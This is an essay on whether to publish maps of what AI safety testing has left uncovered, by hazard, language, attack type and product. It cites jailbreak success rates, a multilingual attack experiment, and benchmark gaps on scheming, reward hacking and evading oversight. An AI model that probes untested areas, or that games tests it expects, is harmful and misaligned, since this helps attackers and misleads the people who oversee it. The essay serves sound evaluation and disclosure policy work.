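# Whether to publish maps of what AI safety testing has not covered

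## What a map of untested areas is and who would read it

AI safety testing means finding out whether an AI system will produce harmful output or take harmful actions, and under what conditions. Developers test their own models before release. Academics, government institutes and specialist companies test them too, usually afterwards. None of them can test everything, because a single chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in dozens of languages, and there are more ways to attack it than any team has time to try. Testers therefore choose what to examine, and they leave some areas untested while covering others well.

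A *coverage map* is a document or dataset that shows which areas testers have examined, how thoroughly, and which areas they have not examined. People disagree about publishing these maps because many different groups could use them. Testers could use one to decide what to work on next, and a hospital or regulator could use one to see what a safety claim leaves out. But someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime could use it to find a starting point, and a developer could use it to learn which tests to prepare for and which problems to ignore. The publisher can release all of the map, part of it, or none of it.

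### A grid of forty cells

*Evaluation coverage* is the set of hazards, attack types, languages, settings and products that safety tests have examined. As an invented example, suppose testers care about four hazards, five languages and two types of attack. Attacks are either single-turn, where the attacker sends one message, or multi-turn, where the attacker works towards the goal over a conversation. That gives 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 combinations, or *cells*. Each box below holds two cells, single-turn first and multi-turn second. "T" marks a tested cell, "thin" a cell with few or poor tests, and a dash an untested cell.

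| Hazard | English | French | Hindi | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | T / T | T / thin | T / – | T / – | thin / – |
| Fraud | T / T | T / thin | thin / – | – / – | – / – |
| Self-harm | T / T | T / – | thin / – | thin / – | – / – |
| Chemical weapons | T / T | thin / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |

Thirteen cells are tested, seven are thin and twenty are empty. A publisher could describe this at three levels of detail. An *area-level* map lists broad fields, with entries such as "testers have done little on multi-turn attacks outside English." That sentence covers sixteen cells, two of them thin and fourteen empty, without identifying any of them. A *cell-level* map lists exact combinations, such as multi-turn attacks on fraud in Hausa. A *product-level* map adds the name of a product, showing which cells are empty for one company's assistant. Products add another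 axis to the grid, so ten products turn 40 cells into 400, and a cell that testers have filled for one assistant may be empty for another.

Deciding which areas to label "thin" takes a lot of judgment. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audits 20 datasets that bear on safety in Hausa, Swahili and French. The makers of one dataset used the same machine translation for Hausa and Swahili and set a minimum quality score of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, but the makers released the Hausa material anyway. For each language, one native speaker had checked twenty sampled pairs. Anyone who drew a map from the dataset's list of languages would mark Hausa as tested.

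The percentages depend on how someone draws the grid and weights its cells. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks on language models into a grid of four targets and six techniques. They then checked which of the 24 cells the main public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule) reach. The benchmarks covered at most 6 cells, or 25%. When the researchers weighted each cell by the number of attack types in it, the same benchmarks covered about 80%, because benchmark designers have focused on the areas with the most research. The researchers prefer the 25% figure because they consider research attention a poor guide to how much a threat matters. That seems right, but readers still need to know how a map's makers counted in order to interpret its headline number.

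Some empty cells matter more than others. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) introduces the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test's designers had in mind and the people who use the system. An empty Hausa column matters a lot for an assistant with many users in northern Nigeria. It matters less to ordinary users of an assistant sold only in France, but an attacker there can still use a translator to put a request into Hausa.

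### Untested, weak and exploitable

*Red-teaming* means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would. With language models, red-teamers mostly look for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get help that a model would normally refuse to give. They write these by hand or use software that generates and refines them. The testing company Gray Swan runs open red-teaming competitions. *Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an online record last updated in December 2026, lists 19 of them since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant.

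A red-teamer who breaks a model has learned something that no coverage map contains. People often run together three different claims here:

- "Nobody has tested this" is a claim about testers. Onuoha and colleagues found no dataset of any kind with a self-harm label for Hausa. That leaves open how a model would answer a Hausa speaker in crisis.
- "This is weak" is a claim about a model, and it needs a result. One dataset in the same audit has such a result: refusal of harmful requests ran near 90% in English and at roughly 40% in Hausa. A failure that someone has produced and can reproduce is a *demonstrated weakness*.
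- "Here is how to exploit it" is a set of instructions, such as the wording of a prompt that worked.

A model is not necessarily weak in an untested cell, because protections can carry over from tested ones. Safety training in one language may help in another, and a filter built against one attack may stop similar attacks, though neither is guaranteed. Evidence is needed to establish whether untested cells are weaker on average. Onuoha and colleagues observe that multi-turn attacks in African languages still work and that good multi-turn test data in those languages is missing, but they do not claim that one causes the other. The lack of good data might have left the weakness in place, or developers might have neglected the data because nobody had yet shown them a weakness.

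An area that has been tested may still be weak. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 6.2% chance of succeeding against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and a 2.9% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A map would mark this area as tested for both models, but an attacker choosing between them would learn more from these results than from a blank cell.

Security researchers customarily handle demonstrated weaknesses through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the product's maker privately and publishes after the maker has fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. This assumes that someone has found a flaw and that the maker can fix it. With an empty cell on a map of untested areas, there is no flaw to report, and a gap across a whole area, such as multi-turn attacks outside English, doesn't belong to one company. Coordinated disclosure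 therefore gives only limited guidance on what to do with a map.

### Maps that anyone can already read

Researchers, campaigners and vendors have published maps at all three degrees of detail. The broadest is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), in which Yu, Engelmann and colleagues review 210 safety benchmarks. They searched machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences and a preprint library by keyword, checked the abstracts by hand, and coded the benchmarks in batches. They found no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

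They then sorted the benchmarks by how well people understand the risk and whether safety testers are looking for it. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known dangers, mostly with prepared prompts. Another 33 test for new forms of dangers that testers already anticipate, five for problems that other fields have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, and two for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. The review also found that 143 benchmarks (68%) use single-turn exchanges. Only 72 (34%) include an explicit statement of the risks they leave out, and the first of the review's ten recommendations is that every benchmark should have one. The team asks readers to treat the counts as trends rather than exact measurements.

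*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a regulator's list: the abilities and tendencies that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should assess under the Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act. The researchers had a language model match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to 13 abilities and 9 tendencies from the Code, after first checking its labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Over 100,000 questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods. Only 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 concerned autonomy. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

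Those zeros are less alarming than they look, because the six benchmarks consist largely of exam questions, common-sense puzzles and questions about social bias, which can't test whether a model can copy itself. One month earlier, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had published a table of dangerous-capability tests that developers had reported. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have entries in it for AI research and for scheming, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions. Google DeepMind alone had reported five tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could get around oversight. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out specialised and often confidential tests, and argue that evidence outside the standard public benchmarks does little for public accountability. They have a point about accountability, but "untested"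 on a coverage map nearly always means that the researchers found no test in the sources they searched.

Full cells can also be misleading. *Bench-2-CoP* counts 9,502 benchmark questions as tests of handling images, sound and other media, but most of them only describe a picture in words, as Prandi and colleagues themselves point out.

The Future of Life Institute table is a coarse product-level map. It covers one named model from each of seven developers in four areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI research, and scheming. Half of the 28 boxes read "None". DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 have "None" in all four areas, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has it in two. The entries record what each developer reported, so "None" can mean that the developer ran a test but did not report it.

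*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, did something similar for biological weapons alone. Ho and Berg went through the model reports of eight companies, release by release. Anthropic had described ten different biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had described four for o3 and o4-mini. They found nothing on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run such tests. They also noted that even the fullest set of tests barely covered hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment.

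Product-level maps have grown since, and Gray Swan's tracker now holds reports on 78 models. It has results for 54 models on biological misuse but only 20 on reward hacking, which is cheating to complete a task. It lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, so a patient reader can work out what is missing for each. The company keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

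Some vendors even publish what they have not tested in their own products. *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's evaluation of its product, has a "Coverage gaps" section where the vendor tells customers that it has not evaluated attacks hidden in images, voice jailbreaks, very long documents, or languages beyond those in two public benchmarks.

The EvalEval coalition, a network of researchers who study AI evaluation, has mapped how thoroughly AI's social impacts are evaluated. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of content moderators. Developers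 averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that difference probably comes from the method, because outsiders' papers were included for evaluating one of the subjects, while developers' reports scored zero on every subject they skipped. Even so, the developers' average means that they typically mentioned a subject vaguely or not at all.

The authors of these maps differ in the side effects they worry about.

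| Map | Degree of detail | Misuse or side effect that the authors name |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Area-level | None among their stated limitations |
| Prandi and colleagues | Area-level | None among their stated limitations |
| Iyer and colleagues | Cell-level: attack target by technique | The data are "not intended for" generating attacks or automating exploitation |
| Onuoha and colleagues | Cell-level: hazard by language | Readers could cite the gaps as a reason to stop investing in these languages |
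| Reuel and colleagues | Developer by subject, with data on single models | Developers could respond with superficial compliance |
| Ho and Berg | Product-level, for one hazard | Dangerous details could spread, which they think explains only part of the companies' silence |
| Future of Life Institute | Product-level, in four broad areas | None in the table |

Attackers hardly appear in the right-hand column. Ho and Berg consider them, but in relation to the details of tests rather than the list of gaps. Iyer and colleagues come closest with their note on intended uses, but their licence lets anyone reuse the data, so the note is only a request. The others' silence doesn't mean they found maps to be harmless. They may have thought the danger too small to mention, or they may not have thought about it.

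### Readers and the detail they need

Ho and Berg ask whether biological tests are for the public and scientists, the companies themselves, or policymakers. They note that the answer can reasonably change what a company discloses. The intended audience can also reasonably change what a map of untested areas discloses.

Buyers, regulators and the public mostly cannot test a model themselves. Reuel and colleagues observe that people who adopt a model commonly rely on the results its developer reports, partly because running their own evaluation takes computing power. Regulators also rely on reported results. These readers need to know about a particular product, and a loose summary can mislead them. For example, Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili material to an international testing exercise on AI agents, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Onuoha and colleagues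 consider it serious work. But a buyer who hears that a national institute has run safety tests in Swahili may conclude that someone has checked for hate speech, self-harm and jailbreaks, none of which this exercise covered.

Outside attackers have only the access that any customer has. They want either help that the product should refuse or control over someone else's assistant. Their needs are uncomfortably close to the buyer's, because they too care about a particular product and can't use a gap in the field at large until they pick a target. An area-level map adds little to what they can already learn from the published reviews.

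Some developers whose products are tested read the map as a list of work to do, while others use it to see which questions testers will probably ask next and prepare the model for those questions alone. Reuel and colleagues worry about this kind of superficial compliance. Developers also know more about what has been tested than the people who made the map, because they know which tests they ran and never reported.

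Other testers want to know where to work next. Iyer and colleagues show how they might pick an empty cell, list the attack types that belong in it, gather published research on those attacks, and decide what a test would have to measure. They did this for attacks that make a system slow or expensive to run, and found that none of the six benchmarks they audited records the necessary measurements, such as response time and cost. A tester can do this with a cell-level map that names no product.

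## The case for publishing the map

The case for publishing rests on a difference between the map's readers: attackers can look for gaps by trying things, and most other people can't. It has four premises:

1. Attackers can find gaps by trying, so keeping the map secret gives little protection.
2. Buyers, regulators and most testers cannot see the gaps unless someone tells them.
3. Testers and funders put their effort into gaps they can see.
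4. A good safety result misleads people unless it comes with a list of what the tests left out.

If all four premises hold, publication helps defenders more than attackers, and evaluators should publish unless they have a specific reason not to. The case can succeed even if attackers learn something from the map, as long as defenders gain more. The premises can also fail separately. If testers ignored every gap they read about, a hospital could still use the map to choose a different product. If attackers could not find gaps by trial and error, the map would give them real help, and supporters would have the much harder task of showing that the benefits outweigh it.

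### Who supports which part

Most of the people who defend these premises were writing about how to report a single test, so their advice only partly applies to a map of a whole field. ISED, the Canadian industry department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, states the default most plainly in *What information should AI evaluators share?*: "the default posture should be to maximize transparency". ISED asks evaluators to state, at a minimum, a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It does not list untested areas among the things to withhold, but it tells evaluators to consider what readers could infer from anything they publish about adversarial tests. A cautious evaluator could cite that advice as a reason to withhold a cell-level map of jailbreak tests.

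Canada also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union develop shared methods for testing AI. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network tells outside evaluators to specify what a test covers and "acknowledge any excluded aspects". This advice mostly concerns tests of what a model can do and leaves out red-teaming, where a list of exclusions would interest attackers more. Official literature already describes gaps by area. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes under the heading "Evidence gaps" that systematic tests of AI agents' reliability are limited and lack common standards.

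*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria were revised after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. One criterion asks developers to explain which threat each test is relevant to, partly so that outsiders can "identify any important gaps in the set of risks that evaluations cover". The standard would not produce a map by itself, because a developer could meet every criterion with a single well-described test, but it would give mapmakers much better information.

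*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test each model both before and after adding safeguards, and report both sets of results. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a proposal by 34 authors to help outside researchers who find flaws in AI systems. The researchers would get a standard report form and a promise that companies won't sue them for good-faith work. A coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company and later to the public. The proposal covers demonstrated weaknesses rather than untested areas, but like the case for publishing the map, it is motivated by the worry that outsiders see too little.

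Developers also accept part of the case. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for large AI developers, lists "Study Limitations" among the things developers can safely publish. All five groups would withhold some information.

| Who | What the public would see | What they would keep back |
|---|---|---|
| ISED | Purpose, method and limits of each test | Dangerous datasets, attack methods that could help misuse, many of the test questions |
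| McCaslin and colleagues | Which threat each test bears on, and enough about the method to judge it | Hazardous details, with a statement from an independent body that has seen them |
| Bowen and colleagues | At least whether a model crosses set thresholds of dangerous ability | Exact methods and results where these are dangerous, which government institutes would see |
| Longpre and Appel | Flaws that outside researchers report | Sensitive flaws, until a set period ends |
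| Frontier Model Forum | Main findings and limitations of biological-safety studies | Specific weaknesses of models, training data, private datasets |

### Attackers can look for themselves

Bowen and colleagues describe how attackers can get past a model's safeguards by using jailbreaks, stealing the model, or misusing a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. Attackers can do all of this without knowing what the developer tested. Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher, adds in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that defenders work from a fixed list of harms and attackers don't. Attackers also get quick feedback. Someone who wants help with fraud can try a prompt and see whether it works, and doesn't care whether testers have covered that part of the map.

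Critics can answer that a published map would still make gaps easier to find. If untested cells are weaker on average, an attacker who had the forty-cell grid could start with its twenty empty cells and skip the rest. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), which compares transparency in computer security and in AI, calls the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it "in a technical sense correct", because attackers must first work out how the system works. But it argues that people who rely on secrecy become overconfident, and that in the long run secrecy tends to leave systems weaker. Delaying an attacker still has some value, which depends on how much effort probing takes.

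### Kerckhoffs's principle

This reply comes from a rule in cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a good military cipher. One was that the system must not need secrecy, so that it "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". A cipher has a method and a key. An army can change the key quickly, but the method is hard to keep secret, because so many people use it, and slow to replace. The designer should therefore assume that the enemy knows the method and make the cipher's security depend on the key. Security engineers now apply the same thinking to computer systems in general, and they use "security by obscurity" as an insult.

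Kerckhoffs advised designers to build ciphers that would withstand an enemy who had read the plans. Publishing the plans of such a cipher does little harm. It invites attacks, but if the cipher is well studied, experts expect it to hold. They have no results on which to base that expectation for the empty cells in a coverage map, so nobody knows whether the system would withstand an attack there.

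A chatbot also has nothing like a key, which is a small secret that keeps a system safe when everything else about it is public and that its owner can replace in minutes. If an attacker finds a type of request that works, the developer may have to retrain the model or build a new filter. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) mentions Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity might be a better comparison for AI than computer security, mainly because flaws in AI and biosecurity are both hard to fix. Hall and colleagues themselves add that people can game a measure once they know it counts, a problem with no good equivalent in security.

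Part of Kerckhoffs's principle does apply here. A developer who leaves a cell of the map untested and hopes that nobody notices is relying on obscurity, which Kerckhoffs warned against. But the developer can fix this by testing the cell, without publishing anything. So the principle supports publication only to the extent that publication leads developers to test more cells.

Security engineers also write *threat models*, and this practice supports the map better. A threat model states what a system protects against, under what conditions, and what it does not protect against. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers have made good progress on the first part but much less on "negative guarantees", meaning precise accounts of what a system does not protect against. Ideally, anyone who thought of a new threat could check whether the account covers it. A coverage map is a rough step towards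 such an account.

Threat models are useful because people can act on them. The makers of a disk-encryption program can warn that it doesn't protect files while the computer is unlocked, and users can lock their computers. A map showing that there are no self-harm tests in Hausa is useful to a health service choosing a chatbot, but much less useful to a person in crisis who speaks only Hausa.

### What buyers and regulators cannot see

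Even detailed safety reports leave out a lot. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three reports failed seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison. None gave a sample question, a full description of how testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or a concrete result that would have disproved the developer's conclusion. The reports predate the standard, so they show what developers chose to include without it.

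One case from this comparison shows how a filled cell can hide a gap in testing. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, where the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had not ignored that recommendation, which SecureBio published only after OpenAI's report. But a regulator who read the report would have seen no improvement from o1 to o3, when there had been some.

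Specialists have trouble as well. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed method for judging whether safeguards work or comparing them between models. Longpre and Appel point out that companies' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which can deter researchers from looking for flaws. Bowen and colleagues found that independent testers mostly examined models with the safeguards on, possibly because companies gave them no other access.

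An opponent could accept all of this and still object that developers can show regulators a map in private, and that most buyers wouldn't understand it. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share details with government institutes, but they want a wider pool of reviewers because the science is young and testers sometimes work under severe time pressure before a release. On buyers, Hall and colleagues reply that few people understand encryption, yet everyone who uses it benefits from experts having examined it in public. Both are good reasons to show the map to many experts, but weaker reasons to show it to everybody, unless nobody can say in advance which experts will be useful.

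### Whether testers follow the map

Mapmakers often hope to change what other people test. Prandi and colleagues ask benchmark designers to work on neglected subjects such as autonomy and self-replication before refining tests of well-covered ones. They also suggest that the EU AI Office, which oversees the Union's rules for general-purpose models, use their list of gaps to call for specific new tests.

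Outsiders may also notice a harm that the map doesn't list at all. Gaikwad's *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* gives the example of a 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud by the security researcher Ross Anderson. Academic cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics of bank security, but Anderson found that almost all the fraud came from badly built systems, setup mistakes, and human procedures that criminals exploited. Gaikwad argues that testers who search harder within a list of harms will rarely discover that the list is incomplete, because noticing a missing harm usually takes someone who knows a setting where it occurs. People with that knowledge need to be able to read the list to correct it.

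Seeing a gap doesn't guarantee that anyone will close it, as another of Gaikwad's examples shows. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and their makers had calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. Researchers published evidence in 2005 that skin colour affected the readings, but no fix followed. In 2020 another team reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

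Gaikwad answers that people close such gaps when new funding, venues or rules push them to. From 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. It then reversed the policy and has since expected trials to include women. The answer is reasonable, but it weakens the premise, because publication gives funders and regulators something to act on without ensuring that they will.

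### A pass mark without a list of omissions

More sources make the false-assurance argument than any other. Prandi and colleagues warn that an organisation could point to a huge number of tests for bias and falsehoods while leaving whole categories of risk unexamined, creating "a false sense of security". Yu and colleagues recommend listing exclusions so that readers don't mistake a benchmark score for a complete safety assessment. Some reviewers have begun to score developers on how well they justify their exclusions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 0% on this criterion because it left out nuclear and radiological risks, AI research and manipulation without explaining why.

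In a small experiment reported in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and got no unsafe answers. He then machine-translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. An English-only report would have given this model a perfect score. The exact rate deserves little weight, because another AI model judged the answers, no native speakers checked them, and the 375 trials were not independent, since each language used the same 75 requests. But the model gave at least five unsafe answers for each of the five languages.

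Bowen and colleagues show how leaving out one kind of test can mislead even when all the tests are in one language. They measured four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with multiple-choice questions. They then rewrote some of the questions as 39 openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on dangerous chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
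|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

Knowledge scores alone could not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, nor could compliance rates alone distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old, and 39 requests is a small sample. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues' *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the work, stresses that this was an illustration rather than a formal safety evaluation. At the time, Google had reported tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, and Anthropic had reported tests only of a version of Claude that rarely refused.

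McCaslin and colleagues cite older scandals at Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and at the drug company Merck, which obscured evidence of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A list of what testing had left out would hardly have stopped Volkswagen, which cheated on a test everyone knew about. Vioxx is a closer parallel, because doctors were relying on incomplete evidence.

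Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a harm to Yoruba speakers may never reach the people who write the fixes. This weakens the objection that developers will learn about the omissions from users' complaints and fix them without a map. Gaikwad accepts that developers do make such fixes. In 2023 researchers had reported a 79% jailbreak rate on GPT-4, far above the rate in his own test, although the two tests used different models.

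Bowen and colleagues raise a different objection to their own proposal, which is that a developer needs only one sound argument that a model is safe. If the model lacks dangerous knowledge, the developer need not test whether it refuses dangerous requests, and marking this as a gap would alarm people for no reason. They reply that the next model may have such knowledge, and its developer will then need safeguards that have already been tested. This reply is persuasive for a regulator planning ahead but matters less to someone buying the current model. A map could serve both by recording why a cell is empty.

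Maps can also create false impressions. Some readers will take "untested" to mean "unsafe", and others will assume that a long list of gaps is complete. Clear labels help with the first mistake, but the second is harder to prevent because mapmakers can't list a hazard that nobody has thought of. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, includes a way to correct errors after publication. Each report would name a team to answer challenges and link to a form for submitting them, and confirmed mistakes would lead to a correction or more testing.

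## The case for withholding the map

Opponents of publication can accept that buyers and testers would learn something from a map. Their concern is that attackers would also read it and learn which places are worth trying. Once the map is published, nobody can take it back. Developers may need a long time to fix the weaknesses attackers find, and some weaknesses may have no fix. The worst harms on the grid, such as those from chemical weapons, require only one successful attacker.

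These claims depend on each other. Directing attackers' attention does little damage if developers can fix whatever they find within days, and a permanent mistake is bearable if it is small. Together, the claims describe a harm that may be unlikely but would be large and lasting. Opponents of publishing therefore need to show that the risk outweighs the public benefit, but they don't have to show that a disaster is likely. Showing only that one is possible isn't enough, because someone could say that about almost any publication on AI safety.

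### Attention as a hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) classified the ways true information can cause harm. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to an idea or fact that is especially useful for doing harm, even if it is already public. There are so many ways to do harm that an attacker "faces a vast search task", and anyone who singles out the most effective ones shortens that search.

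In AI testing, the wording of a working jailbreak is a data hazard. The observation that a model refuses less often in Hausa than in English is closer to an idea hazard. A coverage map need not contain either. Someone who reads that multi-turn fraud attacks in Hausa are untested still has to write the requests, keep up the conversation and find out whether the model complies. The map at most suggests where to begin this work, which a published method would spare them.

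A map may not even do that. Bostrom's definition covers "particularly potent" ideas, and an empty cell may be as well protected as its neighbours. A map fits the definition only if empty cells are weaker on average than tested ones, or if the mapmaker picks out the gaps that matter most. Bostrom notes that as defenders get better at focusing on their greatest vulnerabilities, their conclusions may become more useful to an enemy. Ranking the gaps by likely harm saves testers a lot of time, but it may save attackers time too.

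Bostrom also gives publishers reasons to hesitate before hiding anything. An adversary who notices someone trying to hide information may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He catalogues harms and deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits of information, so his work explains how a map could help attackers but does not indicate how much.

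### The al-Qaeda message

The standard example of an attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee. The journalist Alan Cullison found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion of 2001. The seller said they had been stolen from Atef's office. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the message. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, for all the danger of biological weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" through its frequent warnings that they were simple to make. The next month, the two men started a chemical and biological weapons programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

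This is good evidence that public warnings can influence an attacker, since al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the story. He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

Other evidence suggests different origins for al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that al-Qaeda's structure included a committee on such weapons from the early 1990s, and that in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. The accounts can be partly reconciled if al-Qaeda already wanted a terrible weapon and got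 the idea of which kind to try from the warnings, which is how an attention hazard would work.

But officials had warned that an entire class of weapon was devastating and easy to make. Such a warning encourages an attacker far more than hearing that nobody has run a test. The officials had also exaggerated how easy it was. Al-Qaeda's first scientist failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor was working in a laboratory in Kandahar when the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies had thought, but nobody has found a usable weapon.

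The message shows that warnings once helped draw a terrorist group into a field of research. It doesn't show how often this happens, or whether a list of untested areas would have the same effect. Even in this case, the harm is uncertain, because al-Qaeda spent its effort on a programme that failed.

### Weaknesses that are hard to fix

Opponents can find a more general test of when publication helps attackers in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Both sides borrowed their reasoning from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. Researchers who published similar models in full replied that attackers would build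 their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether reasoning about software flaws applies to AI research at all.

In their framework, attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not so skilled that they would probably have discovered it themselves. Defenders' gains depend on the same two conditions and on three others: how many more people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can reach everybody who needs it.

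Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that some other group will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, the fact that similar maps are already public isn't enough to justify publishing a new one.

Software flaws do well on this test because makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Door locks do badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and office buildings use, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and owners around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand.

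Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often more like the locks, because it exploits social habits that no update can change. Criminals had recently used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake voices might need to monitor ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases". They leave out benefits other than security, such as holding laboratories to account, and offer their conclusion as only one input to a decision.

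Their framework applies to coverage maps better than their conclusion does. They were mainly thinking of research that gives people a new ability, such as producing fake news cheaply. An empty cell in a coverage map instead concerns a possible weakness in a product, which the developer can at least try to fix.

| What the balance depends on | Flaw in ordinary software | Empty cell on a coverage map |
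|---|---|---|
| Whether attackers would learn of it anyway | Often, because people keep finding new flaws | Possibly, by trying requests |
| Whether attackers can use what they read | Yes, if someone supplies working code | Only after they find a request that works |
| Whether more people look for a solution | The maker has a specific flaw to fix | Testers must first find out whether a weakness exists |
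| Whether a good solution exists | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Unknown until someone tests; retraining may only make failures rarer |
| Whether the solution reaches everyone | Mostly, through automatic updates | Quickly for an online assistant; not for copies that people have downloaded |

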